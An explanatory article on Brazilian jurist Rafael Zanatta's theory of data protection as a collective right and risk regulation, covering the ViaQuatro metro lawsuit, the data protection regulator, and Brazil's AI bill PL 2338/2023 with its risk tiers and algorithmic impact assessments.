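# Rafael Zanatta on risk-based AI regulation and data rights in Brazil

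## Zanatta, Data Privacy Brasil and the Brazilian AI bill

Rafael Zanatta is a Brazilian jurist and the executive director of Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights non-profit. He argues that data protection is a collective right, belonging to groups and society as well as individuals. He also argues that a law on artificial intelligence should impose duties before any harm occurs, with heavier duties for greater risks. Both ideas are relevant to Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a draft law). The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, which was still debating it in October 2026.

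### Career

Zanatta earned his first degree in law at the State University of Maringá, in southern Brazil. He holds master's degrees in the philosophy and general theory of law from the University of São Paulo and in law and political economy from the University of Turin. He worked as a researcher at the São Paulo law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research institution, and as a project lead at InternetLab, a research centre for internet law and policy. He then ran the digital rights programme at Idec, the consumer institute that brought a lawsuit over face-reading cameras in the São Paulo metro.

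According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Rafael Zanatta to its Board of Directors* (2025), he helped found the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (Rights in the Network Coalition), an alliance of Brazilian digital rights organisations, in 2016 and took an active part in drafting Brazil's general data protection law. He therefore came to the AI debate having already helped, as an advocate, to get a major technology law through Congress.

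Zanatta defended his doctorate at the University of São Paulo's Institute of Energy and Environment in February 2023. His doctoral studies included a period at the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam. The same year he published *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil* ("The Collective Protection of Personal Data in Brazil"). According to Tech Policy Press' *Rafael Zanatta*, he had earlier edited a volume on the sharing economy and the law and another on data, digital markets and competition, and had been a visiting researcher at The New School in New York. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of São Paulo's law school.

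Since January 2025 he has also been a non-voting alternate on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups. He was elected to the seat, on the civil society side of the board, after its previous holder became vice-chair.

### Data Privacy Brasil

Data Privacy Brasil began in 2018 as a training school. Zanatta co-founded a research association that grew out of it in 2020, and the two merged in 2026. The organisation now describes its work as education, research and advocacy, and says it has trained more than 6,000 professionals. Its research teams cover digital platforms and markets, governance and regulation, and what it calls "asymmetries and power", which includes state surveillance and public authorities' use of personal data.

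Data Privacy Brasil's funding policy allows it to refuse donations that conflict with its principles, and an independent group reviews any donation above 200,000 reais. The organization explains these rules in its public profile but does not name its donors there.

Its ties to the state matter more for the AI bill. The organisation has trained staff from the national data protection regulator, other government bodies and the justice system. Its co-founder Bruno Bioni represents civil society on the regulator's advisory council. The bill would give the regulator a much larger job, so Zanatta and his colleagues are arguing for the expansion of an institution they have worked with. This experience gives them knowledge that few outside critics have, but it is also a reason not to treat them as disinterested.

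Bioni also needs to be distinguished from Zanatta because he was the member from Data Privacy Brasil on the commission of jurists that the Senate appointed to draft rules for AI, and Zanatta was not on it. Bioni has written separately on related questions, including a book on the function and limits of consent and another on the principle of accountability. He now chairs the organisation's Members' Council, where Mariana Rielli also sits. Rielli shared the executive direction with Zanatta from July 2023 until July 2026, so older biographies call Zanatta "co-director", while the current staff list has him as the only executive director. A position paper from Data Privacy Brasil may reflect the views of any of these people, and it is evidence of Zanatta's own view only where he signed it.

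### The data protection law and its regulator

The LGPD (*Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*) is Law 13.709 of August 2018, Brazil's general data protection law. It covers companies and public bodies, and requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal ground, such as consent, legitimate interest or the protection of credit. In February 2022 a constitutional amendment made the protection of personal data a fundamental right.

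The ANPD, the national data protection regulator, interprets and enforces the LGPD. It issues regulations after public consultation, carries out inspections, and hears complaints from individuals when a company or public body has failed to answer them by the legal deadline. The president chooses the five directors who run it, and Congress must approve them.

The ANPD had a weak start. A provisional measure created it in December 2018, but it began to function only in November 2020, inside the office of the president. It had 36 appointed posts and no career staff, and drew its whole workforce from other public institutions. In 2022 it became a separate legal entity, and in September 2025 the government turned it into a full regulatory agency, a change that Congress confirmed in February 2026, according to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) ("Detailed Annual Report 2025").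 With its new status, the agency gained 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists and a second statute to enforce, a 2025 law on the protection of children and adolescents online.

The ANPD's funding has not grown with its tasks. Its president, Ortunho Junior (2025), presented the figures to the Chamber of Deputies in December 2025 in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* ("Importance, Planning, Proposals and Actions of the National Data Protection Agency"). The number of public servants at the agency rose from 50 in 2021 to 157 in 2025, but its budget fell from 38.1 million reais in 2022 to 14.0 million in 2025. That year the telecommunications regulator had 280 million reais in discretionary funds, and even the film agency, the next poorest agency listed, had three times as much as the ANPD. Ortunho Junior put the ANPD's total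 spending needs for 2026 at about 39 million reais with the planned expansion and 24.7 million without it, but its allotment was 15.6 million.

The inspection record is correspondingly modest, with 27 cases completed since 2021, 55 in progress and six sanctions. Ortunho Junior presented this as deliberate "responsive" supervision, which tries to correct conduct before punishing it. That may be true, but the agency's small budget also left it little room to supervise differently.

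The ANPD has nonetheless put AI on its regulatory agenda, and in 2025 it selected three start-ups for a "sandbox", a supervised setting where firms test AI products while the regulator studies their effect on fundamental rights. Ortunho Junior also told the deputies that the ANPD was preparing to be the central regulator of the SIA, the national system for AI regulation and governance that the AI bill would create.

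### The bill from 2020 to 2026

In September 2021, the Chamber of Deputies passed the 2020 bill, PL 21/2020, by 413 votes to 15. The bill set out general principles and few concrete duties. It then went to the Senate, which appointed the commission of jurists on which Bioni served. The commission worked from March to December 2022.

In May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced a new bill, PL 2338/2023, which is based on the jurists' proposals and sorts AI systems by their degree of risk. In Brazil, the house where a bill starts has the last word on any changes the other house makes. Introducing a new bill therefore gave the last word to the Senate instead of the Chamber, where the 2020 bill started.

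A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, rewrote the text during 2024 under the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes of the right-wing Liberal Party. In the Brazilian Congress, a rapporteur writes the report on a bill and the version that members vote on. The CTIA approved the bill on 5 December 2024 by symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed texts in which members do not register individual votes. Brasil de Fato reported that day that government and opposition had reached a deal before the vote, and that Gomes had cut several passages to make it possible. The full Senate agreed within hours to treat the bill as urgent and passed it on 10 December.

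Five months later, on 6 May 2025, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered the creation of a special committee and set its first meeting for 20 May. He named Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had been rapporteur for Brazil's tax reform, as rapporteur. According to Congresso em Foco (2025), such a committee normally has a deadline of 40 plenary sessions, which can be extended. The bill then goes to the floor of the Chamber, and returns to the Senate if the deputies amend it.

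Under the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) ("Work Plan") of 27 May, the committee would hold public hearings from June to September, then draft a report, debate it and vote on it. The first hearing was to return to the definition of an AI system and the advantages and drawbacks of different models of regulation. The deputies were thus reopening questions that the Senate had spent more than two years on, and the quick ratification that some supporters may have hoped for was never likely.

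On 8 December 2025 the president sent Congress a bill proposing a "National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence", the same SIA that PL 2338 already contained, according to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) ("Referral No. 121/2025"), a document of the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB). Under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal administrative bodies, and PL 2338 came from a senator. The supervision system therefore now depends on two bills.

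A vote seemed close in June 2026, but on the 9th Motta ruled it out for that week. He told reporters that Ribeiro had not finished his report, that other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and that the deputies still had to talk to the Senate, as Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* ("Motta Postpones Vote on AI Regulation and Awaits Agreement with Senate"). The talks matter because the Senate has the final say and could strike out any changes the deputies make without its agreement.

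By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) ("Congress Postpones Completion of the Legal Framework and AI Will Live in Legal Limbo") said this left companies in a partial regulatory vacuum, since the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign applied immediately. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) ("Aguinaldo Defends a Leading Role for Brazil in the New Digital Economy") reported that he was continuing his work on the digital economy during the campaign.

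On 1 October 2026 the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) ("Dropped at US–China Meeting, AI Regulation Is under Examination"). Deputies consider attached texts together. Narrower AI bills were also before Congress, including one on the governance of AI in the public sector.

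After the elections, the Chamber approved a bill on competition in digital markets. Motta celebrated the approval on 3 December, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* ("Motta Celebrates Approval of the Digital Markets Bill"). No report of a vote on the AI bill had appeared by 5 December 2026.

Because of the delay, the final decision on the bill may fall to a Senate quite different from the one that agreed on the text in 2024. In October voters filled two of each state's three Senate seats, and the winners take office in February 2027. If the Chamber amends the bill after that, the new Senate will decide on the final text.

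## Data protection as a collective right and as risk regulation

### The case for individual control

The most familiar view of data protection is that each person should control the data about them. A company gives notice of what it collects and why, and the person consents or refuses. Lawyers call this right informational self-determination. Silva (2019) explains in *A proteção de dados pessoais e seus desafios regulatórios* ("Personal Data Protection and Its Regulatory Challenges") that the right gained ground in Europe in the last decades of the twentieth century, in reaction to new tools for storing and cross-referencing data.

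There are good arguments for letting individuals decide how their data is used. Some shoppers like advertising that matches their tastes while others find it intrusive, and consent lets each of them choose. There is also a moral argument based on Silva's view that personal data is part of someone's personality, which needs a private space where that person can explore their own mind without fear of reproach. If Silva is right, the person should decide what leaves that space, and a prosecutor or association that decides for them takes away some of that freedom.

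In *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil*, the book version of his doctoral thesis, Zanatta (2023) recounts how Brasscom, a technology industry association, campaigned for a narrow definition of "personal data" while Congress was drafting the LGPD. Brasscom wanted the term to cover only information that identifies someone exactly and precisely. It argued that knowing a person likes sport or literature identifies nobody and harms nobody's privacy. It also argued that a wider definition would bring nearly all data from human activity under the law and hold back new businesses, but Congress chose the wider definition.

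Silva herself concludes that data protection relies too heavily on consent, and she wants risk regulation to complement it. Zanatta's objection is more basic. He thinks the individual is the wrong starting point for regulating many modern uses of data.

### The groups that profiling creates

Zanatta begins with how companies use the data they hold. Machine learning software sorts records into clusters by statistical similarity and derives rules of the form "people with traits A and B will probably have trait C". Nobody has to choose the categories in advance, and the company doesn't need to be interested in any particular person. Zanatta borrows an image from the philosopher Luciano Floridi: each sardine believes the net is meant for her, but the fisherman wants the whole shoal. On this view, the law has to protect groups in order to protect the people in them.

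In one example, Zanatta describes people who use certain photo filters on Instagram, play certain songs on Spotify and search for tranquillisers. An algorithm could group them as probably depressed and more likely than others to buy alcohol, and an advertiser could send them all alcohol advertisements every day. The people in the group have no ties to each other and do not know that it exists.

Refusing consent does little to protect a person from profiling, because the prediction about them draws on other people's behaviour. A company may also build the profile using only device data with no names attached, and can then deny that it processes personal data. Zanatta concludes that profiling gives rise to an "algorithmic diffuse interest", which people share because the same process has sorted them. Since these people cannot organise, prosecutors, public defenders and associations must be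 able to investigate and sue on their behalf. Individual rights remain alongside this collective protection, and he argues that protecting the group also protects each member's autonomy.

The theory's weak point is that people grouped together by a profile are not necessarily all harmed by it. Zanatta reports, without disagreeing, the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt's view that generalising about people is ordinary and often desirable. Hildebrandt also points out that many profiles, including those that insurers use, are only probabilistic, so some members lack the trait that defines the group. Such a profile may raise one customer's premium and lower another's. The theory therefore needs a test for when profiling becomes abusive. Offence to dignity works well as a test for the alcohol advertisements but much less well for the premiums, and Zanatta himself says that lawyers still have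 to develop better theories of the harm.

### Diffuse rights in Brazilian law

Brazilian law already had a category for interests that no individual owns. Article 81 of the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 divides claims brought on behalf of many people into three kinds. The data protection examples below come from Zanatta's book.

| Kind of right | Who holds it | Can it be divided? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
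| Diffuse | An indeterminate set of people, linked only by circumstances | No | Making the health ministry stop handling the population's records insecurely |
| Collective | An identifiable group with a legal relationship to each other or to the defendant | No | Making WhatsApp stop passing its users' metadata to other Meta companies |
| Homogeneous individual | Identifiable people whose separate claims have a common origin | Yes | Compensating each victim of a leak at a credit bureau |

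The idea of diffuse rights grew out of environmental disputes. When a factory poisons a river, it harms everyone who depends on the water, and the river cannot be cleaned for only one of them. In 1977 the Italian jurist Mauro Cappelletti published an influential essay on who should be able to sue in such cases, and Brazilian scholars of court procedure adapted his ideas. A 1981 environmental law let prosecutors sue over damage to nature. In 1985 Congress created the public civil action, a lawsuit in which prosecutors or associations defend the environment, consumers and other shared interests. Public defenders gained the power to bring these lawsuits in 2007.

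The courts soon applied the theory to consumers. In 1991 the Superior Court of Justice heard a case about imported meat that might carry contamination from Chernobyl. It rejected the argument that each person could protect their own rights, because the danger concerned everyone. Brazil thus had collective lawsuits long before it had a general data protection law. Europe, by contrast, had data protection law for decades before the European Union adopted its 2020 directive on collective actions for consumers, as Zanatta notes.

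The same facts can fit more than one row of the table. Kazuo Watanabe, who helped draft Article 81, illustrated this with a lawsuit over unlawful school fees. If the prosecutors had requested a refund for each family, the case would have concerned homogeneous individual rights. They instead asked the court to bring the fees into line with the rules, so the case concerned a collective right. Zanatta follows Watanabe and thinks it useless to decide in the abstract which data rights are diffuse. His thesis is narrower than the slogan "data protection is a collective right" suggests, because he holds that the right has both individual and collective sides and that the claimant's request determines which side a court has to deal with.

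The LGPD lets claimants defend data rights in court individually or collectively. Zanatta criticizes it for giving associations no express right to question how a company assessed the impact of its own processing, and groups no express right to contest inferences about them.

### Riskification

The second half of Zanatta's theory deals with duties that apply before anyone suffers harm. In March 2018, five months before Brazil enacted the LGPD, Zanatta (2018) described a change in data protection that "some" called *risquificação*, or riskification. He quoted a definition from his own earlier essay for the Rede de Pesquisa em Governança da Internet (Internet Governance Research Network). It has four components:

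- wider collective protection of rights, interwoven with the work of an independent data protection authority;
- regulatory instruments that apply *ex ante*, meaning before harm occurs;
- intensive use of risk management methods, to strike a balance between risks, innovations and "immunities", or protections against certain uses of data;
- collective negotiation, which goes beyond the two-sided relationship between a person and whoever processes their data.

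Zanatta wrote that riskification means recognising that the problems are collective, regulating these markets with more precaution, and giving groups of citizens new ways to contest what companies do. His model was again environmental law, with its impact studies and frequent public civil actions. He complained that the data protection bills then before Congress paid little attention to any of this.

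By 2023 Zanatta was more positive about the result. The LGPD's provisions on collective lawsuits had changed little during drafting, and companies had not opposed them. Telecommunications firms had even cited them to argue against creating a data protection authority, saying that prosecutors and consumer bodies could already do the job. Zanatta calls this a remedy turning into poison. The episode helps to explain why his definition ties courts and regulator together, since people can use either one to argue against having the other.

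One can still doubt that law has this much power over the market. Prazeres (2022), in *Autodeterminação informacional vs. Regulação do risco* ("Informational Self-Determination versus Risk Regulation"), uses Niklas Luhmann's sociology to examine the choice between the two models. In Luhmann's theory, law sorts events into lawful and unlawful, while the economy sorts them into having and not having. Each reinterprets the other's signals in its own terms, and neither can direct the other. Prazeres adds that the economy adapts quickly to new technology and law slowly.

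If that is right, a company will treat a duty to assess risk as a cost, pay it and carry on, and it can do the same with consent forms. Zanatta's version of risk regulation partly addresses this, because a lawsuit that takes a product off the market changes the company's calculation. But this depends on courts granting such orders and on the regulator, the ANPD, having the means to check risk assessments, and its budget has been shrinking.

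### Idec v ViaQuatro

The book's main example of a successful lawsuit is the case against ViaQuatro, the private company that runs the Yellow Line of the São Paulo metro. In 2018 ViaQuatro issued a press release announcing its "Interactive Digital Doors", advertising screens on the platforms with lenses that counted the people looking at them. Software then estimated whether each face was male or female and whether it showed anger, joy or neutrality. A researcher from Lavits, a Latin American network for surveillance studies, alerted Idec. Zanatta, then at Idec, writes that he helped build the lawsuit, so he describes it as a participant.

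Idec investigated for three months with Lavits and a group from the University of São Paulo's law school, and filed a public civil action on 30 August 2018. The LGPD was not yet in force, so Idec based its claim on the constitution, the consumer code and a 2017 law on the rights of public service users. It argued that ViaQuatro was conducting a forced opinion poll on people who had already paid for their journey. Idec asked the court to forbid the collection of biometric data without consent at seven stations and to order compensation for individual passengers. It also asked for at least 100 million reais for the Diffuse Rights Fund, to pay for consumer protection and digital privacy projects.

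ViaQuatro replied that its system detected faces but recognised nobody. It said the software analysed each image in the computer's memory, stored no pictures and produced only statistics, and that a passenger who watched the screen on several days would count as a new person each time. This defence had already succeeded in a separate suit that three people brought over the same doors. They lost in two courts because they could not show that the company had stored sensitive data or injured them in any other way.

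In Idec's action, by contrast, Judge Adriana Cardoso suspended the doors on 14 September 2018, finding it unclear why the company captured the images and how it treated the data. Employees covered the lenses with black tape. Instituto Alana and the research institute Iris then supported Idec. Alana argued that the law forbids using children for advertising research, and Iris argued that even an analysis lasting milliseconds counts as processing personal data. Iris also pointed out that the technical experts had not examined the system's network traffic or databases.

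In May 2021 Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled for Idec. She held that ViaQuatro had failed to prove that it stored no personal data, and that even face detection involved biometric data. She barred the company from capturing passengers' images, sounds or other data through the doors without their prior consent. She refused compensation for individuals because Idec had given her nothing from which to calculate their losses. But she awarded 100,000 reais, a thousandth of what Idec had demanded, for collective moral damage, which covers injury to a community's values and requires no proof of actual loss. The São Paulo appeal court upheld the judgment in May 2023, though Zanatta does not say how much ViaQuatro finally had to pay.

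Zanatta sees the case as a turning point, because the court condemned the commercial use of a whole crowd without asking what each passenger had lost. An individual suit over the same machines failed, which supports his view. But the ruling breaks less sharply with individual control than he suggests. ViaQuatro may switch the doors back on if it obtains passengers' consent, and the judge relied partly on each person's right to their own image. The passengers were also a visible crowd on a platform, and people whom an algorithm has grouped without their knowledge would be much harder to represent.

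### Proving harm to a group

Other associations fared worse. In 2018, the consumer association Adecc sued Facebook for 10 million reais over a leak of 50 million users' data. The judge dismissed the case because he found the association's stated aims too broad for it to represent all consumers. Another group, Sigilo, sued the digital bank Nubank after a complaint on Twitter, and asked for 15,000 reais per consumer plus 10 million for the fund. The judge called the group a front for a law firm and penalised it for bad-faith litigation.

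From these cases Zanatta draws practical advice for NGOs:

- Document the violation thoroughly before suing, and bring in other organisations.
- Choose practices that affect an indefinite number of people.
- Ask the court to stop the practice, since this requires no proof of damage.
- Keep any claim for individual compensation separate, because judges tend to demand firm evidence of each loss.

He counts Idec's request for individual damages as a mistake.

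The same difficulty has arisen in the UK. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the claimant sought £750 for each of several million iPhone users whom Google had tracked without consent. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that loss of control over data does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation and that the users' situations differed too much for a uniform sum. According to Zanatta, lawyers for large companies have since cited the decision in Brazil against claims for collective moral damage.

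A lawsuit that asks only for an order to stop a practice avoids the question of damage, but someone still has to prove that the practice exists and is unlawful. ViaQuatro had advertised its system, but opponents of a company that profiles people quietly have much less evidence to use.

Public defenders found one way around this in their case against the Companhia do Metropolitano de São Paulo, which runs other lines of the metro. The company had signed a 58 million reais contract for cameras capable of facial recognition. In February 2020 the defenders and several NGOs, including Idec, filed a preliminary action to obtain documents, which showed that the company had not assessed the system's impact on data protection. In March 2022 the defenders brought a public civil action under the LGPD, arguing among other things that errors would affect black passengers most. They sought 42.8 million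 reais in collective damages and did not seek individual damages.

Judge Cynthia Thomé let the company install the cameras but barred it from using facial recognition, and an appeal judge upheld her order in April 2022. Both orders were interim and left open whether the system was legal. The company had argued that facial identification was a minor function, for finding missing people or suspects, and that the LGPD did not cover public security, an issue that also arises with police cameras. Zanatta treats the case as a model of how to litigate, but Data Privacy Brasil took part in the preparatory meetings, so again he is not a detached observer.

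Another problem is who may speak for people who do not know they form a group. Cappelletti favoured lawsuits by private associations but warned that they could themselves become centres of power and oppression, and he wanted judges or prosecutors to check them. The Sigilo ruling was a check of this kind. The Adecc ruling shows the drawback of such checks, since Zanatta thinks defending consumers was plainly part of that association's purpose.

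### Data centres and the information environment

Zanatta ends the book by arguing that Brazil already has most of the procedural tools it needs, and that old ideas about privacy are the greater obstacle. He wants courts to make more use of "social harm", a category for damage to the quality of life of a whole community. He writes that Brazil created institutions to protect the natural environment and can do more to build a just "informational environment".

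His organisation has since taken up similar language. Data Privacy Brasil's *Brenda Cunha* page, a researcher's profile that also lists the organisation's publications, includes an article titled "Beyond Digital Rights: Towards a Fair Information Ecosystem?". Its summary warns against splitting digital rights into narrow specialisms such as privacy, freedom of expression and AI regulation. The listing names no author, so the article is evidence of the organisation's position but not necessarily of Zanatta's.

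Zanatta co-wrote an article on data centres with Bruno Bioni and Mariana Rielli for COP30, the United Nations climate conference that Brazil hosted in November 2025. Brazil was offering generous tax incentives for data centres. According to Data Privacy Brasil's summary, the three argued that the government should tie these incentives to a collective right of access to environmental information. Otherwise, they warned, the policy could deepen the injustices that the conference was trying to undo.

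This applies the environmental model to the buildings and machines behind digital services. The theory fits this case more easily than profiling, because people who live near a data centre can see that they share a problem, and nobody can divide the local environment among them. A right to information would not by itself let them stop a project, but it would give them evidence to take to a regulator or a court.

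## Duties graded by risk or general principles alone

### The case for principles

The 2020 bill, PL 21/2020, left most decisions about AI to later rules. In September 2021 the Chamber passed a version with only ten articles, which the Federal Senate's *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020) gives in English. The articles set out eight principles, including respect for human dignity, transparency, security and a "search for neutrality". People would have the right to know when they are talking to a chatbot and who operates it. The bill only recommends that developers and operators identify and reduce bias that conflicts with existing law.

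The state could make specific rules for AI "only when absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. The public bodies responsible for each sector would monitor risks, set rights and duties, and recognise self-regulatory institutions. Companies could point to their own codes of conduct as signs of compliance.

The bill directs regulators to match their intervention to each system's risks, and to weigh those risks against the system's benefits and against the risks of doing the same job without AI. Both sides of the Brazilian debate therefore accept that greater risks justify heavier rules. They disagree over whether Congress should name the high-risk uses and set duties for them in advance.

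To avoid overregulation, Luísa Canziani, the rapporteur in 2021, put no absolute bans and no advance definition of high-risk AI in her text. She left both to later legislation, regulation or self-regulation by each sector. Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2024), quote her warning that people's insecurity and ignorance about a new technology "can lead to regulatory excesses", which she wrote discourage adoption and prevent innovation. She told the Chamber that failing to pass the bill that day would hold back investment, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* ("Chamber Approves Social Aid for Cooking Gas").

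Frente Digital celebrated the vote as an important step for innovation and economic development. Figueira and colleagues describe Frente Digital as a lobbying group. They cite reporting by The Intercept Brasil that one director of the think tank behind the group also headed an association representing Uber, 99 and iFood, and that the think tank gathered support for the bill from Google and Facebook. They conclude that opponents of state regulation had captured the debate. They may be right, but that would not make the argument for principles wrong.

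Carlos Affonso Souza, Fabro Steibel and Ronaldo Lemos made the best version of that argument in defence of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the model for the 2020 bill. They held that a law written for one technology soon has little application, or even restricts innovation, once the technology changes. AI has since provided an example. Canziani, who now chairs the Chamber's committee on the AI bill, said in Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025) ("Chamber Wants a New Approach to the Senate's AI Bill") that her 2021 text came before ChatGPT and generative AI. A list of dangerous uses drawn up that year might have become outdated.

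She also said in that interview that small and medium-sized developers might be unable to afford to comply with a law as complex as the Senate's text, though she gave no estimate of the cost. Her other objection was that Brazil already has a civil code, a consumer code and the LGPD to deal with questions such as liability.

The Chamber considered and rejected duties that would apply before an AI system was developed or used. The original bill, which the deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced in February 2020, allowed the use of an AI system only after an adequate assessment of its aims, benefits and risks. It also let public authorities ask companies to publish an AI impact report. Canziani's version contained neither provision. During the vote, the Workers' Party proposed requiring a public impact study before anyone developed a high-risk system, but the Chamber voted the amendment down.

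### Why Zanatta wants specific rules

The opposing view appears most directly in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, which Zanatta wrote with Mariana Rielli in December 2024. They recall that much of the private sector wanted a law based on principles in 2021 and 2022, and that Data Privacy Brasil answered in Senate hearings that a federal law "without specific rules for excessive and high-risk situations would be ineffective". The statement is a joint one, but it agrees with what Zanatta wrote alone in 2018 about riskification, his term for the shift towards collective protection and duties set in advance.

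Data Privacy Brasil (2021) argues this point more fully than Zanatta and Rielli do, in a technical note on Bismarck's original bill. According to the note, principles are hard to enforce because they are so general, and the bill gave nobody adequate means to supervise companies or compel them to act. The organisation also pointed to the LGPD, which created a data protection impact report but gave too little detail on how to prepare one. This left companies uncertain about what the law required and made the report harder to put into practice. The organisation therefore wanted Congress to specify the minimum contents of an AI impact report.

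According to the same note, strict commands and penalties have also proved insufficient in the past, and regulation should combine rules and principles. The AI bill has both. Zanatta and Rielli count twenty foundations and seventeen principles in it, in addition to its specific duties.

"Ineffective" is too strong. Idec's suit over the face-reading doors in the São Paulo metro relied on the constitution and general consumer law, because the LGPD was not yet in force, and a judge still suspended the doors within weeks. Broad rules can stop a harmful use of technology. But those doors were in public view, whereas a person turned down by a scoring system may never learn that the system exists. Zanatta's case for advance duties is strongest for such hidden systems, because a lawsuit against them is unlikely without those duties.

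### The classes of risk

Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) compare risk classes to a pyramid in *Temas centrais de regulação de IA* ("Central Themes of AI Regulation"), a study for Data Privacy Brasil. Systems at the bottom carry few duties, those in the middle are lawful if companies meet certain conditions, and the law forbids those at the top. Zanatta, then a director of the organisation, did not write the study, but he and Rielli later quoted it with approval.

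A hypothetical retail chain illustrates how the AI bill would apply this idea. The chain buys software that scores job applications and rejects those with the lowest scores. Under the bill, the software's maker is the "developer" and the chain is the "applicator". The details below come from Zanatta and Rielli's analysis of the text that the CTIA, the Senate's temporary committee on AI, approved five days before the full Senate voted.

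Either company could begin with a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that places the system in a risk class before anyone sells or uses it. It is optional, but a company can use the result to show that it has met the law's requirements. Skipping it would not help the chain, because the risk class depends on what the software does.

The next step is to check whether the use is prohibited. The bill forbids AI systems that:

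- induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights;
- exploit people's vulnerabilities to produce the same result;
- predict from personality traits or past behaviour whether someone will commit a crime;
- enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
- let public authorities score people's social behaviour, in an illegitimate or disproportionate way, to decide on access to services;
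- operate as autonomous weapons;
- identify people remotely and in real time in public spaces, with exceptions for criminal justice and emergencies.

Zanatta and Rielli give two examples of the first kind: an app that helps young people make drugs from household products, and a chatbot that plays a character and encourages users to harm themselves. Ordinary recruitment software is not on the list, so the chain may use it.

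It is, however, a high-risk system. The bill puts software that recruits, screens or evaluates candidates in this class, along with systems that decide on promotion or dismissal. Other high-risk uses include selecting students, deciding who receives welfare benefits, setting priorities for ambulances, helping judges to establish facts, supporting medical diagnosis and deciding whom to admit to the country. Some uses, such as selecting students, count as high-risk only if the system is a determining factor in the decision. Zanatta and Rielli mention no such condition for recruitment, so the chain could not avoid this classification just by saying that the software only advises its managers.

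A system's risk class depends on how it is used, not on the technology itself. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) ("Senate Approves AI Bill") gives the example of facial recognition, which is low-risk when used to unlock a phone and high-risk when used to monitor crowds. Authorities could also add new high-risk uses based on the likelihood and severity of harm. This partly addresses the worry about obsolescence, since Congress would not have to pass a new law for every new danger. It also gives regulators more power, and Zanatta and Rielli reported pressure to weaken the provision.

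### What the rejected applicant could demand

Three rights apply to every AI system, whatever its risk. People must be told clearly that they are dealing with an automated system. They keep their privacy and data protection rights, including those in the LGPD. They are also protected from unlawful or abusive discrimination, and can demand the correction of biases that cause it.

The bill covers indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage. Suppose the software marks down applicants with long commutes. It does not use race, but it may reject more black applicants if they tend to live further from the shops. They would have a claim only if the criterion was also unlawful or abusive, and the chain might reply that long commutes make staff late.

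Because the software is high-risk, a rejected applicant would also have the right to ask for an explanation of the decision, to contest it and request a review, and to have a human review it. The explanation must be given free of charge, in simple language and within a reasonable time. Groups affected by a system also hold these rights, which fits Zanatta's view that automated decisions affect people collectively.

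Trade secrets may limit the explanation, and companies have to implement all three rights only as far as the state of the art allows. The second limit could matter a great deal if nobody can say exactly why a complex model ranked one applicant above another. The chain would still have to take "effective and proportional measures", but the applicant might learn only which broad factors counted against her.

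### The algorithmic impact assessment

The chain and its supplier would also have to deal with the algorithmic impact assessment, which analyses a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. The developer or applicator that introduces the system or puts it into circulation must carry out the assessment, according to its role. The supplier clearly has to do one. The chain's duty is less certain because it uses the software without selling it, but a general study of the product would not show the effect on the chain's own applicants. Each company may ask the others involved for the information it needs, subject to trade secrets.

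The assessment must come before the system enters the market and must deal with the specific context. Companies may choose their own method, but they have to cover at least:

- the risks and benefits for fundamental rights;
- the measures that reduce those risks;
- how well those measures work.

A serious assessment of the recruitment software would compare rejection rates for black and white applicants, and for men and women. If the commuting criterion produced a gap, the supplier could remove the criterion, test the software again and record the result. The bill does not prescribe these tests, so a weaker assessment might describe the risk of bias in general terms and assert that staff have received training.

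The companies would have to publish their conclusions, again subject to trade secrets. This could help with the problem associations face in court, since a published conclusion would at least show that a system exists and what its maker knew about it. But a conclusion without the underlying figures would be much less useful. Later regulations are to settle the details of publication and when companies must share the full assessment with their sector's authority. The authorities would also set general criteria and the interval between assessments, and companies may help them.

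Like the 2020 bill, the AI bill thus leaves much to future rules. But under the AI bill the duty to assess would already exist, and regulators would decide how companies must fulfil it.

The LGPD separately requires an impact report, which focuses on the processing of personal data. For the chain, the report would cover matters such as how much data the company collects from applicants and how securely it stores that data. The algorithmic assessment covers the system's effects on people's rights more generally. A company can handle every CV lawfully and still use a ranking that shuts out a group of applicants. The bill allows companies to prepare the two documents together where this saves work.

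Under the 2020 bill, the same applicant would have had much weaker protection. She could have learned the general criteria behind the software if it posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, subject to trade secrets. The bill would have recommended that the supplier look for bias, and the government could have requested information about safeguards once it found a high risk. Neither company would have had to assess the software's effect on rights in advance or publish anything about it. If the applicant sued for damages, she would probably have had to prove fault, because the bill's stricter rule for consumers does not obviously cover job applicants.

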